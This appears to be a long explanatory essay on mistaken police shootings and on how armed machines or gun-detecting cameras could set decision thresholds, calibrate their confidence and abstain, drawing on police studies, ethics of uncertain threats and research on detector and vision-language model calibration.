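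That estimate holds only if the rule caused the difference, which they say they can't show. Their interviews with police officials suggest that the agencies most eager to follow good practice are the ones that adopt the rule, and those agencies may shoot fewer people anyway. The Ford School (2023) raises the same problem about de-escalation training, because departments that require it have fewer police killings but may differ in other ways. The data also have a timing problem, because the information about rules came from a 2013 survey while the deaths went back to 2000, so some deaths probably happened before the agency had the rule recorded in the survey.

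Shjarback, White and Bishopp (2021), in *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document when they…*, compared the ten years before Dallas's reporting rule took effect in January 2013 with the six years after. In a newspaper article reproduced in Grits for Breakfast's *Why txlege should add point and report* (2021), they report that shootings fell from 15.3 to 13.0 a year. Threat perception failures fell from 18% to 4% of the shootings in which the person had a gun or the officer thought they did.

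This is the only field result here that measures the error directly. The percentages imply at most about 28 such shootings in the ten years before the rule and about three in the six years after. If the old proportion had continued, there could have been as many as 14 in the later period, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

But other changes in Dallas could explain the drop. The overall decline in shootings began only in late 2015, almost three years after the rule. The department was also teaching de-escalation in these years, according to WORLD's *Irony in Dallas*, and its chief credited that training with a dramatic fall in excessive force. Some officers pointed instead to falling staff numbers, which kept them from reaching some crime scenes in time. Without a similar city for comparison, nobody can separate these causes. The counts also depend on what officers said they had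 believed, and closer scrutiny might have changed what they said.

The rule could plausibly work if the paperwork makes officers less ready to aim. More of them would then start with the muzzle lower, which roughly halved mistaken shots in Taylor's simulator. Shjarback and his co-authors similarly suggest that officers may take more time to tell real threats from mistaken ones, though they call this speculation.

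Police shooting files leave out the times officers held fire, but reports of pointed guns record some of them. In *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?* (2017), Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues compared 207 Dallas shootings with 1,702 incidents in which officers drew their guns but didn't shoot. Whether the suspect was armed was one of the two best predictors of a shooting. They also found that officers were less likely to shoot Black suspects than White ones. This doesn't rule out bias, because the same pattern would appear if officers drew their guns on Black people with less reason.

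### Too few shootings to count

None of the trials could show whether training prevented mistaken shootings. In Chicago, the 2,070 officers had only 20 lethal-force incidents in the year after training. If one in seven involved a threat perception failure, as in the Los Angeles count described earlier, about three of the 20 would have. Even if all three had involved untrained officers, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

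Researchers therefore measure total force and injuries instead of mistaken shots. These measures are useful only if reducing them also reduces mistaken shots, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Chicago's lowest category of force includes wristlocks, which officers often use on people they know to be unarmed. An officer who learns to argue less with drunk people will use fewer wristlocks but may still mistake a phone for a pistol. Conversely, a department that taught its officers to keep their muzzles low might prevent some deaths without visibly changing its total use of force.

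When Dube and colleagues added lethal incidents to the count of non-lethal force in Chicago, the reduction shrank from 23% to 19% and was no longer statistically significant. This implies that trained officers were involved in slightly more lethal incidents than the control group. There were too few incidents to conclude that the course did harm, and some of those shootings may have been necessary. But the fall in non-lethal force can't be taken as evidence of fewer shootings.

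The gap between the stand-in and the real target is even wider for ICAT. Its designers intended it for encounters with people who don't have guns, while many threat perception failures begin when an officer believes that someone has one. The course was therefore not designed for the man outside the shop, whom a caller has reported as having a gun. Its lessons about distance and cover would probably still help with him, but the Louisville figures don't test that.

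Use-of-force reports can also mislead readers about tactics. Supervisors in Oklahoma City recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of more than 1,300 incidents in which officers used force. They seldom recorded officers moving to a new position or withdrawing, and usually considered those tactics inappropriate to the situation. Officers may rarely create distance when they should, or creating distance may work and so keep those encounters out of the reports, which cover only incidents where force was used.

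### Whether restraint endangers officers

Critics of de-escalation say it teaches officers to respond too slowly to someone who may attack. The reaction-time experiments by Blair and colleagues support part of this, since an armed suspect who has decided to shoot often fires first. Many officers share the worry. In Louisville, 85% agreed before the training that there was a good chance someone would assault them at work.

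The injury data don't show the harm to officers that critics predict. Of the five training studies in the table that measured officer injuries, two found a reduction and three found no clear change. The share of Dallas shootings in which an officer was injured fell slightly after the gun-pointing rule. Jennings and Rubado found no link between such rules and the rate at which officers were killed.

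The Chicago result is the most striking and needs the most caution. Trained officers took about half as many days off for injuries, which Dube and colleagues estimate saved $1,062 per officer, more than the course cost. But they had not planned to study injuries, the effect began to fade in the fifth month, and the injuries included those from falls and car crashes. A few long absences can also greatly change the average.

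Officers' injuries should fall when they use force less often, so injuries per use of force are a better measure of how dangerous the remaining incidents were. In Louisville, officers' injuries fell somewhat more than force did, which suggests that each use of force became slightly safer for them. The risk may have risen in Indianapolis. If the number of injured officers stayed the same there while force fell by 20%, each remaining incident was about 25% more likely to injure an officer. The most likely reason is that officers had resolved the easier encounters by talking and were left with the harder ones, but slower reactions would produce the same increase.

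Most injuries in these studies probably came from struggles, so they are weak evidence about the risk of being shot while trying to identify an object in someone's hand. Fatal attacks on officers are so rare that a trial the size of Chicago's could not detect a change in them either. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that these courses generally get more officers hurt, but it can't show how much an extra half-second adds to the risk for an officer facing a gun.

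## How sure a machine should be before force is used

No training or rule removes all doubt about what a stranger is holding. Anyone who designs an armed machine, or a camera that summons armed people, therefore has to decide how probable a threat must be before the machine acts. Designers can calculate that threshold using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, once someone has said how bad each mistake would be.

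### The decision threshold

Let *F* be the loss from using force on a harmless person, and *M* the loss from failing to stop a real threat. (*F* no longer means the false alarm rate, as it did in the earlier formulas.) The unit can be anything, such as lives, as long as it is the same for both. If *p* is the probability that the person is a threat, using force has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F* and holding fire has an expected loss of *pM*. Force has the lower expected loss when

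$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If the two losses are equal, it is 0.5, and the machine should use force whenever a threat is more likely than not. If *M* is a tenth of *F*, perhaps because the suspect could only injure someone slightly, the threshold is 0.91. If the suspect could kill ten people, *M* is ten times *F* and the threshold drops to 0.09, so the machine should sometimes use force on a person who is probably harmless. By the same logic, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

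Less-lethal force has a smaller *F*, which also lowers the threshold. If pepper gel did a twentieth as much harm as an attacker would, the threshold would be about 0.05. Among people who only just met that threshold, the machine would spray 20 harmless people for each attacker.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues trace it to two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, who weighed the harm of treating a healthy patient against the benefit of treating a sick one. The thresholds doctors actually use have often differed greatly from the calculated ones, so it would be unwise to assume that police officers follow the formula either.

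The simple version counts killing a real attacker as no loss. Elkan's general version assigns a loss to each of the four outcomes. If *K* is the loss from killing an attacker, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *M* − *K*). If an attacker's death counted as much as the victim's, *K* would equal *M*, the threshold would be 1, and nobody could justify killing one attacker to save one victim. Most people reject that result, so they must think that an attacker has lost some of the protection other people have. Philosophers call such a person liable to defensive harm.

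The estimate of *p* also has to stay separate from the losses. A frightened officer may overestimate the chance of a gun and also demand less evidence, which counts the same danger twice. An engineer can make this mistake by adding extra pictures of guns to the training data to make a detector more sensitive, then lowering its alarm threshold for the same reason. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and considering the losses only when making the decision.

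A demanding threshold helps little if the sensor is poor. Suppose a machine judges 1,000 people, 900 of them harmless, and sets its threshold to minimise expected loss. With the bell-shaped curves from the officer's example, and *d′* measuring how well the machine tells guns from phones, the results would be as follows.

| *d′* | Losses | Threshold | Attackers stopped, of 100 | Harmless people harmed, of 900 |
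| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | *M* = *F* | 0.5 | 46 | 16 |
| 2 | *M* = *F*/10 | 0.91 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3 | *M* = *F* | 0.5 | 78 | 12 |
| 3 | *M* = *F*/10 | 0.91 | 50 | 1.2 |

With the weaker sensor and the higher threshold, the machine hardly ever harms anyone by mistake, but it lets 89 of the 100 attackers carry on. That is still the best it can do with a single look, given those losses.

### When another look is worth the delay

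A machine can often get better evidence by waiting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a similar option, ordering a test, to a doctor's choice between treating and withholding treatment. With this option, the doctor should withhold treatment below a lower threshold, treat above an upper one and test in between.

For an armed machine, the main cost of a test is the time it takes. Let *h* be the chance that another look correctly identifies a real threat, *f* the chance that it mistakes a harmless person for one, and *r* the chance that a real attacker strikes during the delay. If the machine looks again and then does what the look suggests, its expected loss is

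$$(1-p)\,f\,F + p\,[1 - h(1-r)]\,M.$$

The first term covers harmless people whom the machine still misjudges. The second covers attackers whom it fails to recognise or who strike before it has finished looking. The two thresholds come from comparing this loss with the loss from holding fire and the loss from using force at once. The table assumes a fairly good look, with *h* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05.

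| Losses | Chance that an attacker strikes during the delay | Hold fire if *p* is below | Use force at once if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *M* = *F* | 10% | 6% | 87% |
| *M* = *F* | 50% | 10% | 64% |
| *M* = *F*/10 | 10% | 37% | 98% |
| *M* = *F*/10 | 50% | 51% | 95% |

If either mistake would cause equal losses and there is a 10% risk of an attacker striking during the delay, a machine that estimates a 70% chance of a threat should look again, although the simple formula gives firing as the better choice. Even if half of all attackers would strike during the delay, looking again is best over a wide range of probabilities. Below the lower threshold, one look that indicated a gun would leave too much doubt to justify force, but the machine can keep watching for more evidence.

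Taylor's muzzle-position experiment shows how large the benefit of a short delay could be. If 900 of 1,000 encounters like the one in the simulator involve harmless people, officers who start by aiming and shoot 64% of those people would shoot 576. Officers who start with the muzzle low and shoot 30% would shoot 270, or 306 fewer.

The drawback is that shots at the 100 people who have guns would come slightly later. By the earlier estimate, based on reaction times that Blair and colleagues measured, this delay would lead to at most about 26 more officers being shot. *M* would have to be nearly 12 times *F* for that harm to outweigh 306 mistaken shots.

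These numbers illustrate the method and don't predict what would happen on patrol. Officers who knew that nine in ten reports of a gun were wrong would probably shoot fewer harmless people from either position. A machine might also gain less from the delay than the officers did.

Each further look is likely to add less than the one before, especially if the camera keeps showing the same dark shape from the same angle. Moving a drone to one side may help more than hovering for another second.

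### Three encounters with an uncertain threat

Whether someone must wait also depends on who bears the risk of waiting. The philosopher Jennifer Page examines "uncertain threats" in *Defensive Killing by Police*. These are movements that could mean a person is about to kill, where the evidence is weaker than in an ordinary attack but too strong to dismiss. Page argues that the general rule for police should differ across three kinds of encounter.

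In the first case, officers arrive at a bank robbery knowing that the robber has already shot a teller. They order a man who fits the description to put his hands up, but his hands move down towards his waistband. Page thinks a rule should permit lethal force here, for three reasons. The shooting makes it more likely that he is reaching for a gun. It is also fair for him to bear more of the risk than the people he has endangered, because his violence created the situation. Finally, waiting could cost many lives if customers are in the line of fire.

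This permission applies only when the violent crime is known, not merely suspected, and officers must still consider whether their shots might hit someone else. In a study of Dallas shootings that Page cites, only 123 of 354 police bullets hit their target. Stray bullets endanger bystanders whether or not the suspect is dangerous, so they raise the threshold for shooting. Poor aim doesn't otherwise change the threshold, since a shot is as likely to miss a harmless suspect as a dangerous one.

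Page's second encounter is similar to the one outside the shop. A shop owner complains about a man lingering after several car break-ins nearby. The man is wearing headphones under his hat and can't hear the officers. When he reaches for his phone to turn the music down, an officer shoots him. Page argues that a rule permitting this would have to meet two conditions. The government would have to show that the rule saves enough lives to justify the mistakes, and police culture would have to value civilians' lives at least as highly as officers'. Page concludes that American policing meets neither.

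The available data can't show whether such a rule saves lives. In 21% of shootings by the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department from 2005 to 2010, deputies thought the person was holding or reaching for a gun but had not confirmed that the person was armed. Deputies found immediately afterwards that 61% of these people were unarmed. That figure probably overstates how often such movements are harmless, because a deputy who shoots someone pulling out a gun will usually report having seen the gun, which keeps the shooting out of this group. Page suggests using slow-motion video to determine what officers could see when they decided to fire, and counting how often each kind of movement led to an attack.

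Because lives must be valued equally, *M* is half of *F* if the officer's shot would certainly kill and a real attacker's shot would have an even chance of killing the officer. The threshold is then 0.67. Some philosophers would set it higher. *When may police kill in self-defence?* argues that officers must sometimes accept more danger than a civilian would before they kill, because their job is to protect other people. Page thinks a democracy may ask this of its police but doesn't have to.

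In the third encounter, a man resisting arrest twists away, kicks the officer in the shins and says the officer has it coming. He then makes a sudden movement that could mean he has a weapon. His aggression, which he could have avoided, seems to make an attack more likely. Page still opposes a rule permitting lethal force. Someone may resist because police have repeatedly stopped him without good reason, or because the arrest is unlawful, and a man who wants to protest or get away may have no wish to kill anyone. Page acknowledges that this last point is a guess about how people behave. Data could confirm or refute it.

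The man outside the shop falls between these cases, because a caller has reported that he has a gun. Page doesn't analyse such reports in detail, but one raises only a suspicion, so it would not meet the condition that makes the bank robbery an exception.

### A machine with no life to defend

Page cites a finding by the legal scholar Franklin Zimring that more than 95% of police killings occur when officers are protecting police lives. A machine that took the officers' place would remove that reason for force. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers for the same reason. When a robot is unsure of its target, a commander can let it be destroyed, so it doesn't need to shoot before it is sure.

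*M* then includes only the harm to other people and the price of the machine. If nobody else is in danger and losing the machine counts for a thousandth of a human life, the threshold is 0.999. Looking again also risks little, since an attacker who strikes during the delay destroys only equipment.

Page's reasons for allowing force in the bank mostly depend on the people there. If customers are still inside, the robber's movement threatens them just as much when a robot is giving the orders, and a long wait could get them killed. If the bank is empty, the only reason left is the higher probability that he has a gun, which doesn't justify killing a man to save a robot. Fairness doesn't justify it either, because a robber who has lost his claim to equal treatment with the people he endangered still matters more than a machine.

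For the man with the headphones, a rule permitting lethal force would fail Page's first condition because no officer or bystander is in danger, so it would save no lives. Resistance to a machine is also weaker evidence of lethal intent. People may ignore a drone because they can't hear it over its rotors, and kicking a robot is a poor sign that someone plans to kill a person.

The argument that a machine can wait to be sure because it is expendable is strongest when it is alone with a suspect. It is much weaker in a school shooting, where the attacker can kill several people while the machine waits. The machine may be the only thing between the attacker and the students, in which case its destruction would matter a great deal. Its expendability still helps, because it can move closer or block a doorway where a person would need cover.

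Arkin also expects robots to do better because they need not feel fear or anger, and could avoid what he calls scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. His example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a machine can make a similar error without any stress. If it bases its starting probability on a false report of a gun, a clear view of a phone may not lower the estimate enough.

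Arkin's evidence about soldiers is also mainly about misconduct. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants or needlessly damaged their property. A robot without anger might avoid such abuses but still mistake a phone for a pistol. Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants as an unsolved problem and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. In a later exchange, he wrote that he does not favour lethal autonomous weapons but finds the present number of civilian casualties unacceptable.

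Lower costs could also undo the benefit. Arkin himself lists faster and cheaper operations among the advantages that encourage armies to adopt these machines. Suppose a machine makes a tenth as many mistakes per encounter as an officer, but a police department sends it to 20 times as many encounters. If the encounters are otherwise alike, the number of mistakes doubles. The encounters may well differ, because a department that risks no officers can respond to weaker reports, and a larger share of the people the machine meets will be harmless.

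Nobody knows how much police would use such machines, so a fair trial would have to measure the total number of people harmed as well as the error rate per encounter. Buyers may also want speed for its own sake. Arkin's list of military benefits includes "faster target engagement", and a customer who pays for that probably won't want a machine that waits while it continues to observe.

### Pricing lives and letting machines judge

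Many people object to putting lives into a formula. One reply is that any rule that permits lethal force carries some risk of killing the wrong person, even if the rule involves no calculation. If officers may shoot only when they see a weapon, for example, some of the people they shoot will have been holding something else. Only a total ban on lethal force avoids this risk, but it means accepting every death that force could have prevented.

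Schmitt and Schauss note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that abstract discussions tend to describe the certainty an attacker needs as a threshold of being "certain enough". Writers disagree about where that threshold belongs. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) puts it at the preponderance of the evidence, or just over 50%.

The harder disagreement is about whether higher stakes can lower the certainty required before force is used. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) describes how many states and scholars let the certainty a soldier needs vary with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. According to the record of a seminar by Haque and Al-Hakim, Haque objects that this approach ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and argues for a minimum level of certainty instead.

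The formula can account for part of this objection. If killing a harmless person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, *F* is ten times *M* and the threshold is 0.91. But if 20 people are in danger, *M* grows 20-fold and the threshold falls to 0.33, whereas a true minimum would stay the same however many people were in danger. Lazar's *In dubious battle* instead rejects a fixed standard like the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. Page illustrates the kind of rule Lazar opposes with a 90% threshold, since enough lives at stake could justify acting with less certainty.

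A fixed minimum of, say, 90% certainty could require a machine that is 89% sure to hold back as a massacre begins. A threshold that falls as the stakes rise gives designers an incentive to imagine the worst, since almost any suspicion justifies force if the imagined attack is large enough. Designers who use such a threshold should therefore have to show evidence for the size of the attack as well as evidence that there is a gun.

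Even an accurate probability can be unfair. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, whose work Page discusses, argues that Black people have a claim not to appear threatening by default in a society that wrongly treats race as a sign of danger. A machine that raised *p* because of a harmless man's race or neighbourhood would give him less protection than it gave another harmless man who made the same movement. Jorgensen suggests that people who defend themselves should rely on signals that others know about and can easily avoid giving. For a machine, this would limit the evidence used to estimate *p*, even if the estimates became slightly less accurate.

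The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, both argued that people should not hand over the decision to kill to a machine, however accurate it is. Every rule for using force implies a threshold of certainty, but that doesn't answer their objection, because someone can accept a threshold and still insist that a person judge whether the evidence meets it.

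In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the strongest form of this objection requires us to think of the robot as doing the killing. If the robot is only a means by which a commander kills, the claim that it fails to respect its victim depends largely on social conventions about what respect requires. Sparrow thinks this is a weaker foundation than critics have sometimes supposed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

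His conclusion can be challenged, because conventions can change, and people may come to see a careful machine as more respectful than a terrified officer. But a convention, such as wearing black to mourn, can matter even if it could have been different. If most people in a city would regard death by machine as a special insult, the city has a reason to avoid it, and lowering the error rate would not remove that reason.

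## How a machine can measure its own uncertainty

To apply a decision threshold, a machine needs *p*, the probability that the person is a threat. Gun detectors instead give each image a score between 0 and 1, which often doesn't match how frequently images with that score contain a gun. Engineers can measure this mismatch, correct some of it, and program the machine not to act when a score is too uncertain.

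### From score to probability

A typical detector is a neural network that turns an image into a raw number, ℓ, which is higher the more the image resembles the guns in its training pictures. A standard function then squeezes ℓ into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}.$$

A raw number of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, and 3 becomes 0.95, but this step doesn't ensure that 95% of the images scoring 0.95 contain a gun. Training tends to make the scores too extreme, because a network can keep lowering its measured error on images it already gets right by pushing their scores closer to 0 or 1.

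Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found extreme overconfidence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images in words) compressed to fit on small computers such as those aboard robots. On 2,000 questions about photographs, the model was right 55.6% of the time, but its average confidence was about 99.9%. Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answers, and these partly reflect how natural the wording is. Even so, the confidence score hardly ever changed, so it couldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

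### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that nine in ten of the images scoring 0.9 contain a gun. To check this, an engineer takes labelled images that the detector didn't train on and sorts them into bins by score. A reliability diagram plots the share of each bin's images that contain a gun against the bin's average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the detector is perfectly calibrated.

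The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of images in each bin. The table shows the calculation for an invented test on 10,000 scenes.

| Score | Scenes | Average score | Share with a gun | Gap | Gap × share of scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 9,900 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
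| 0.2 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0040 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.0017 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.016, which most engineers would consider excellent. But the bottom row contains the scenes that would bring armed officers, and 19 of those 20 are harmless. The average is still low because the easy scenes far outnumber these. Where threats are rare, a buyer should therefore ask for the calibration error among the alerts, which is 0.85 here. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) describes the usual measure for object detectors, which comes closer to this. It compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct, so empty corridors don't count.

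An average can also hide a bias towards one answer. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) asked a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 13,077 yes-or-no questions about what two people in a conversation both understood. When the model also saw the maps they were discussing, its ECE was between 0.17 and 0.19. It was below 0.1 when the right answer was yes but between 0.40 and 0.52 when the right answer was no, because the model was biased towards confident yes answers. If a detector were similarly biased towards "gun", its confidence would be least reliable for people without one.

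### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw number by a constant *T*, which the engineer chooses to make the scores fit a set of labelled images. If *T* is 2, a raw number of 3 becomes 1.5 and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. This corrects general overconfidence, but it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. So it can't fix the problem in the earlier school corridor example, where a 90% score, based on a collection in which half the images showed guns, meant a real probability of a gun of about 1 in 11,000.

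Platt scaling can correct for the base rate because it replaces each score ℓ with *a*ℓ + *b*, where *b* shifts every score by the same amount. With *a* = 1, setting *b* to about −11.5 would make the corridor correction. However, the engineer has to know the base rate to choose *b*, and that rate is hard to estimate when threats are rare. If 1 scene in 100,000 contains a gun, a million labelled scenes would include only about ten with guns.

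Corrections like these can work well on average. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four language models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 when they stated their confidence in words, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for corrected scores. A model's stated confidence would be a poor basis for deciding whether to send armed officers.

But neither correction changes the order of the scores (as long as *a* is positive). If a phone scored higher than a pistol before, it still does, and *d′* stays the same. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), Platt scaling reduced language models' calibration error on questions in African languages, but because the order didn't change, it didn't increase the share of questions the models could answer while staying within their English error rate.

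Confidence can be right on average without depending much on the camera image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined vision-language models after training meant to improve their calibration. Their expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but their confidence did not track their observations and reasoning any more closely, and its link to the visual evidence was the weakest. Such a model might be just as confident about a man whose hand was out of sight as about one whose hand was visible.

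A correction can also become inaccurate when the light or the camera changes. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, cites a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which corrections made after training fell short on changed data. Some detectors stay better calibrated than others. On driving images, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that YOLO detectors, a fast family that many weapon-detection systems use, kept a low calibration error in bad weather. DETR had the largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy of the detectors tested. It is unknown whether this holds for a small dark object in someone's hand.

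### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

Abstention means the machine gives no classification when its confidence is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, an engineer runs the model on labelled examples and ranks its answers by confidence. For each possible cut-off, the engineer calculates coverage, the share of examples the model still answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. If more confident answers are more likely to be correct, selective risk falls as coverage falls.

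Ortiz drew such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since surpassed by newer ones, using 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. When the model answered 98.7% of the questions, it got 23.6% of those wrong. A stricter cut-off reduced the error rate to 9.4%, but the model then answered only 63.7% of the questions. The model's ECE was just 0.018.

Ortiz then cut the number of video frames from about 18 to 6. Median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence. That seems too strong, because the same cut-off still kept the error rate at about 9%, with coverage dropping to 53.7% as the model declined more questions. A third of the questions also concerned things that a single frame can show, so there was little reason to expect lower confidence on those. The result is still a warning for armed machines, because a missing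 frame might be the one that showed the hand clearly.

Where guns are rare, a machine that always answers "no gun" looks nearly perfect on this curve, as it does on any overall measure of accuracy. A sound evaluation would therefore use separate curves for armed and unarmed people. It would also use separate curves for different groups, because a 2021 study cited in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* found that abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups.

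*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) proposes a way for vision-language models to re-examine an image before abstaining. The method scores a claim, such as "the man is holding a gun", with and without the image, and subtracts the second score from the first. This removes the part of the score that doesn't depend on the image, much as an officer might try to set aside a dispatcher's warning. If the result is borderline, the method examines several crops of the image and keeps the highest score.

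Keeping the highest score among the crops would be a serious flaw in a gun detector, because a closer look could strengthen the case for a gun but never weaken it, even if one crop plainly showed a phone. The method sets its final cut-off using scores calculated in the same way, which limits the overall share of false claims but doesn't help the particular man holding the phone. The crops also come from the same picture, so they can't show anything the camera missed.

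### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Even well-calibrated scores don't guarantee a particular miss rate, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) points out. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of labels that will contain the truth at least, say, 90% of the time. For a machine choosing between "gun" and "harmless", the most common version has four steps:

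1. The engineer sets aside *n* labelled images that the network has not trained on, say 99.
2. For each image, the engineer subtracts the score of the correct label from 1. A high result means the network did badly.
3. The engineer sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest, *q*. In general, this is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the engineer will accept.
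4. For a new image, the machine puts every label that scores at least 1 − *q* into the set.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, so a label needs a score of at least 0.3. An image that scores 0.8 for "gun" and 0.2 for "harmless" gets the set {gun}. An image that scores 0.6 for "gun" and 0.4 for "harmless" gets both labels, and the machine abstains. A smaller *q* can produce an empty set, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) also treats as a reason to abstain.

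If *Y* is the true label of a new image *X*, and *C*(*X*) is the set, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

It requires the new image and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the network is, though a poor network gives both labels more often.

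The guarantee covers an average over all scenes, so when threats are rare, a machine that always answered "harmless" would satisfy it. Engineers can calibrate each label separately, an approach that *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes and extends. But to guarantee that the set will omit the label "gun" for at most 1 gun in 1,000, they would need at least 999 images of guns from conditions like those the machine will face. With fewer images, the set would have to include "gun" every time.

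Separate calibration still doesn't provide the probability needed to decide whether to use force, which is how often "gun" is correct when it is the only label in the set. It guarantees only how often the set contains the true label. Where guns are as rare as in the earlier corridor, a machine that gave only "gun" for 1% of harmless scenes, and fired each time it gave that label alone, would nearly always be wrong to fire.

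Average coverage also hides differences between places and times. If the sets contain the truth in 95% of daytime scenes and 70% of night scenes, and four-fifths of the calibration images come from the day, overall coverage is 90%. A police drone that flies mostly at night would have coverage closer to 70%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure, which arises when difficult settings are more common in use than in calibration. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but they can't do the same for every scene. According to *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025), mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for every input without further assumptions about the data.

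### Inputs unlike the training data

Some images are so unlike the training images that the machine should not rely on its score at all. An engineer can detect them by measuring how unfamiliar each image is. The simplest measure is how low the machine's highest score is, and others include the image's distance from the training images and the disagreement among several separately trained networks. The engineer calculates the measure for ordinary images, sets a limit that few of them exceed, and has the machine abstain when an image exceeds it.

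Ultralytics, a company that develops YOLO detectors, illustrates the disagreement method with five small networks trained to predict a curve. At a point within the training range, their predictions averaged 0.86 against a true value of 0.84, and the standard deviation between networks was 0.01. Far outside the range, their predictions averaged −1.17 against a true value of 0.99, but the standard deviation rose to 0.59, and this wider disagreement signaled the error.

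The method works less well for the mistakes that matter most here. A phone held like a pistol looks a lot like the guns in a detector's training pictures, so the detector takes it for a gun, and several networks trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake. For the same reason, such a check could have missed the false alarm over a hand and crisp packet at Kenwood High School.

The check may also reject too much. If most of the training pictures show daylight, a cautious limit could make the machine abstain through most of the night, when it may be most needed. Raising the limit lets odd images through again. Çayli, Xiao and Wang (2026), who detect drones by sound, describe how hard it can be even to separate real targets from recordings that contain only noise.

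### Deliberate deception and repeated frames

All these methods use old cases to assess new ones, and people can exploit that. An attacker who knows about a detector can put a gun in a phone-shaped case or try different grips until one gets past the camera. A prankster can wave a realistic replica to bring the police. Either way, the new image is not exchangeable with the calibration images, because someone chose it for its effect on the machine. An unfamiliarity check may not help, because a good disguise can make the image resemble ones the machine has seen before.

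Errors in consecutive video frames tend to be related, because a phone mistaken for a weapon in one frame looks much the same a thirtieth of a second later. Many developers try to reduce false alarms by requiring the detector to find a weapon in several frames, as *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) does. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur only once in a million. But if glare causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next two, so the false alarm rate may stay near 1%. A machine that added up evidence frame by frame, as in the accumulation model, would become more certain of the same mistake.

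Repeated frames can also make a calibration test look larger than it is. Ten thousand frames from 20 videos provide about as much evidence as a number of independent examples much closer to 20 than to 10,000. Engineers should therefore count encounters instead of frames, and keep all frames from one encounter together when they divide the data.

### Tests on weapons and police footage

No public study appears to report how well a gun detector's scores are calibrated. Studies mostly measure other things, such as precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of weapons detected). *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance* (2025) reviewed 101 studies and found precision between 78% and 99.5%, recall between 83% and 97%, and little validation in real settings. The review warrants some caution because it reports precision "above 199%" for one group of studies,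 which is impossible.

High precision often reflects a test set in which most images contain weapons. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework* reached 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 new images, but only 444 of these had no weapon. Flagging every image would have given about 80% precision on this set, but close to zero in a school corridor, where weapons are rare.

*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a detector that mistook a student's book for a gun until it also received information about the student's posture. Posture information helps when someone holds a book normally, but it could cause a false alarm when a harmless person stands or holds something like a gunman. At Kenwood, the position of the student's hand helped trigger the alert.

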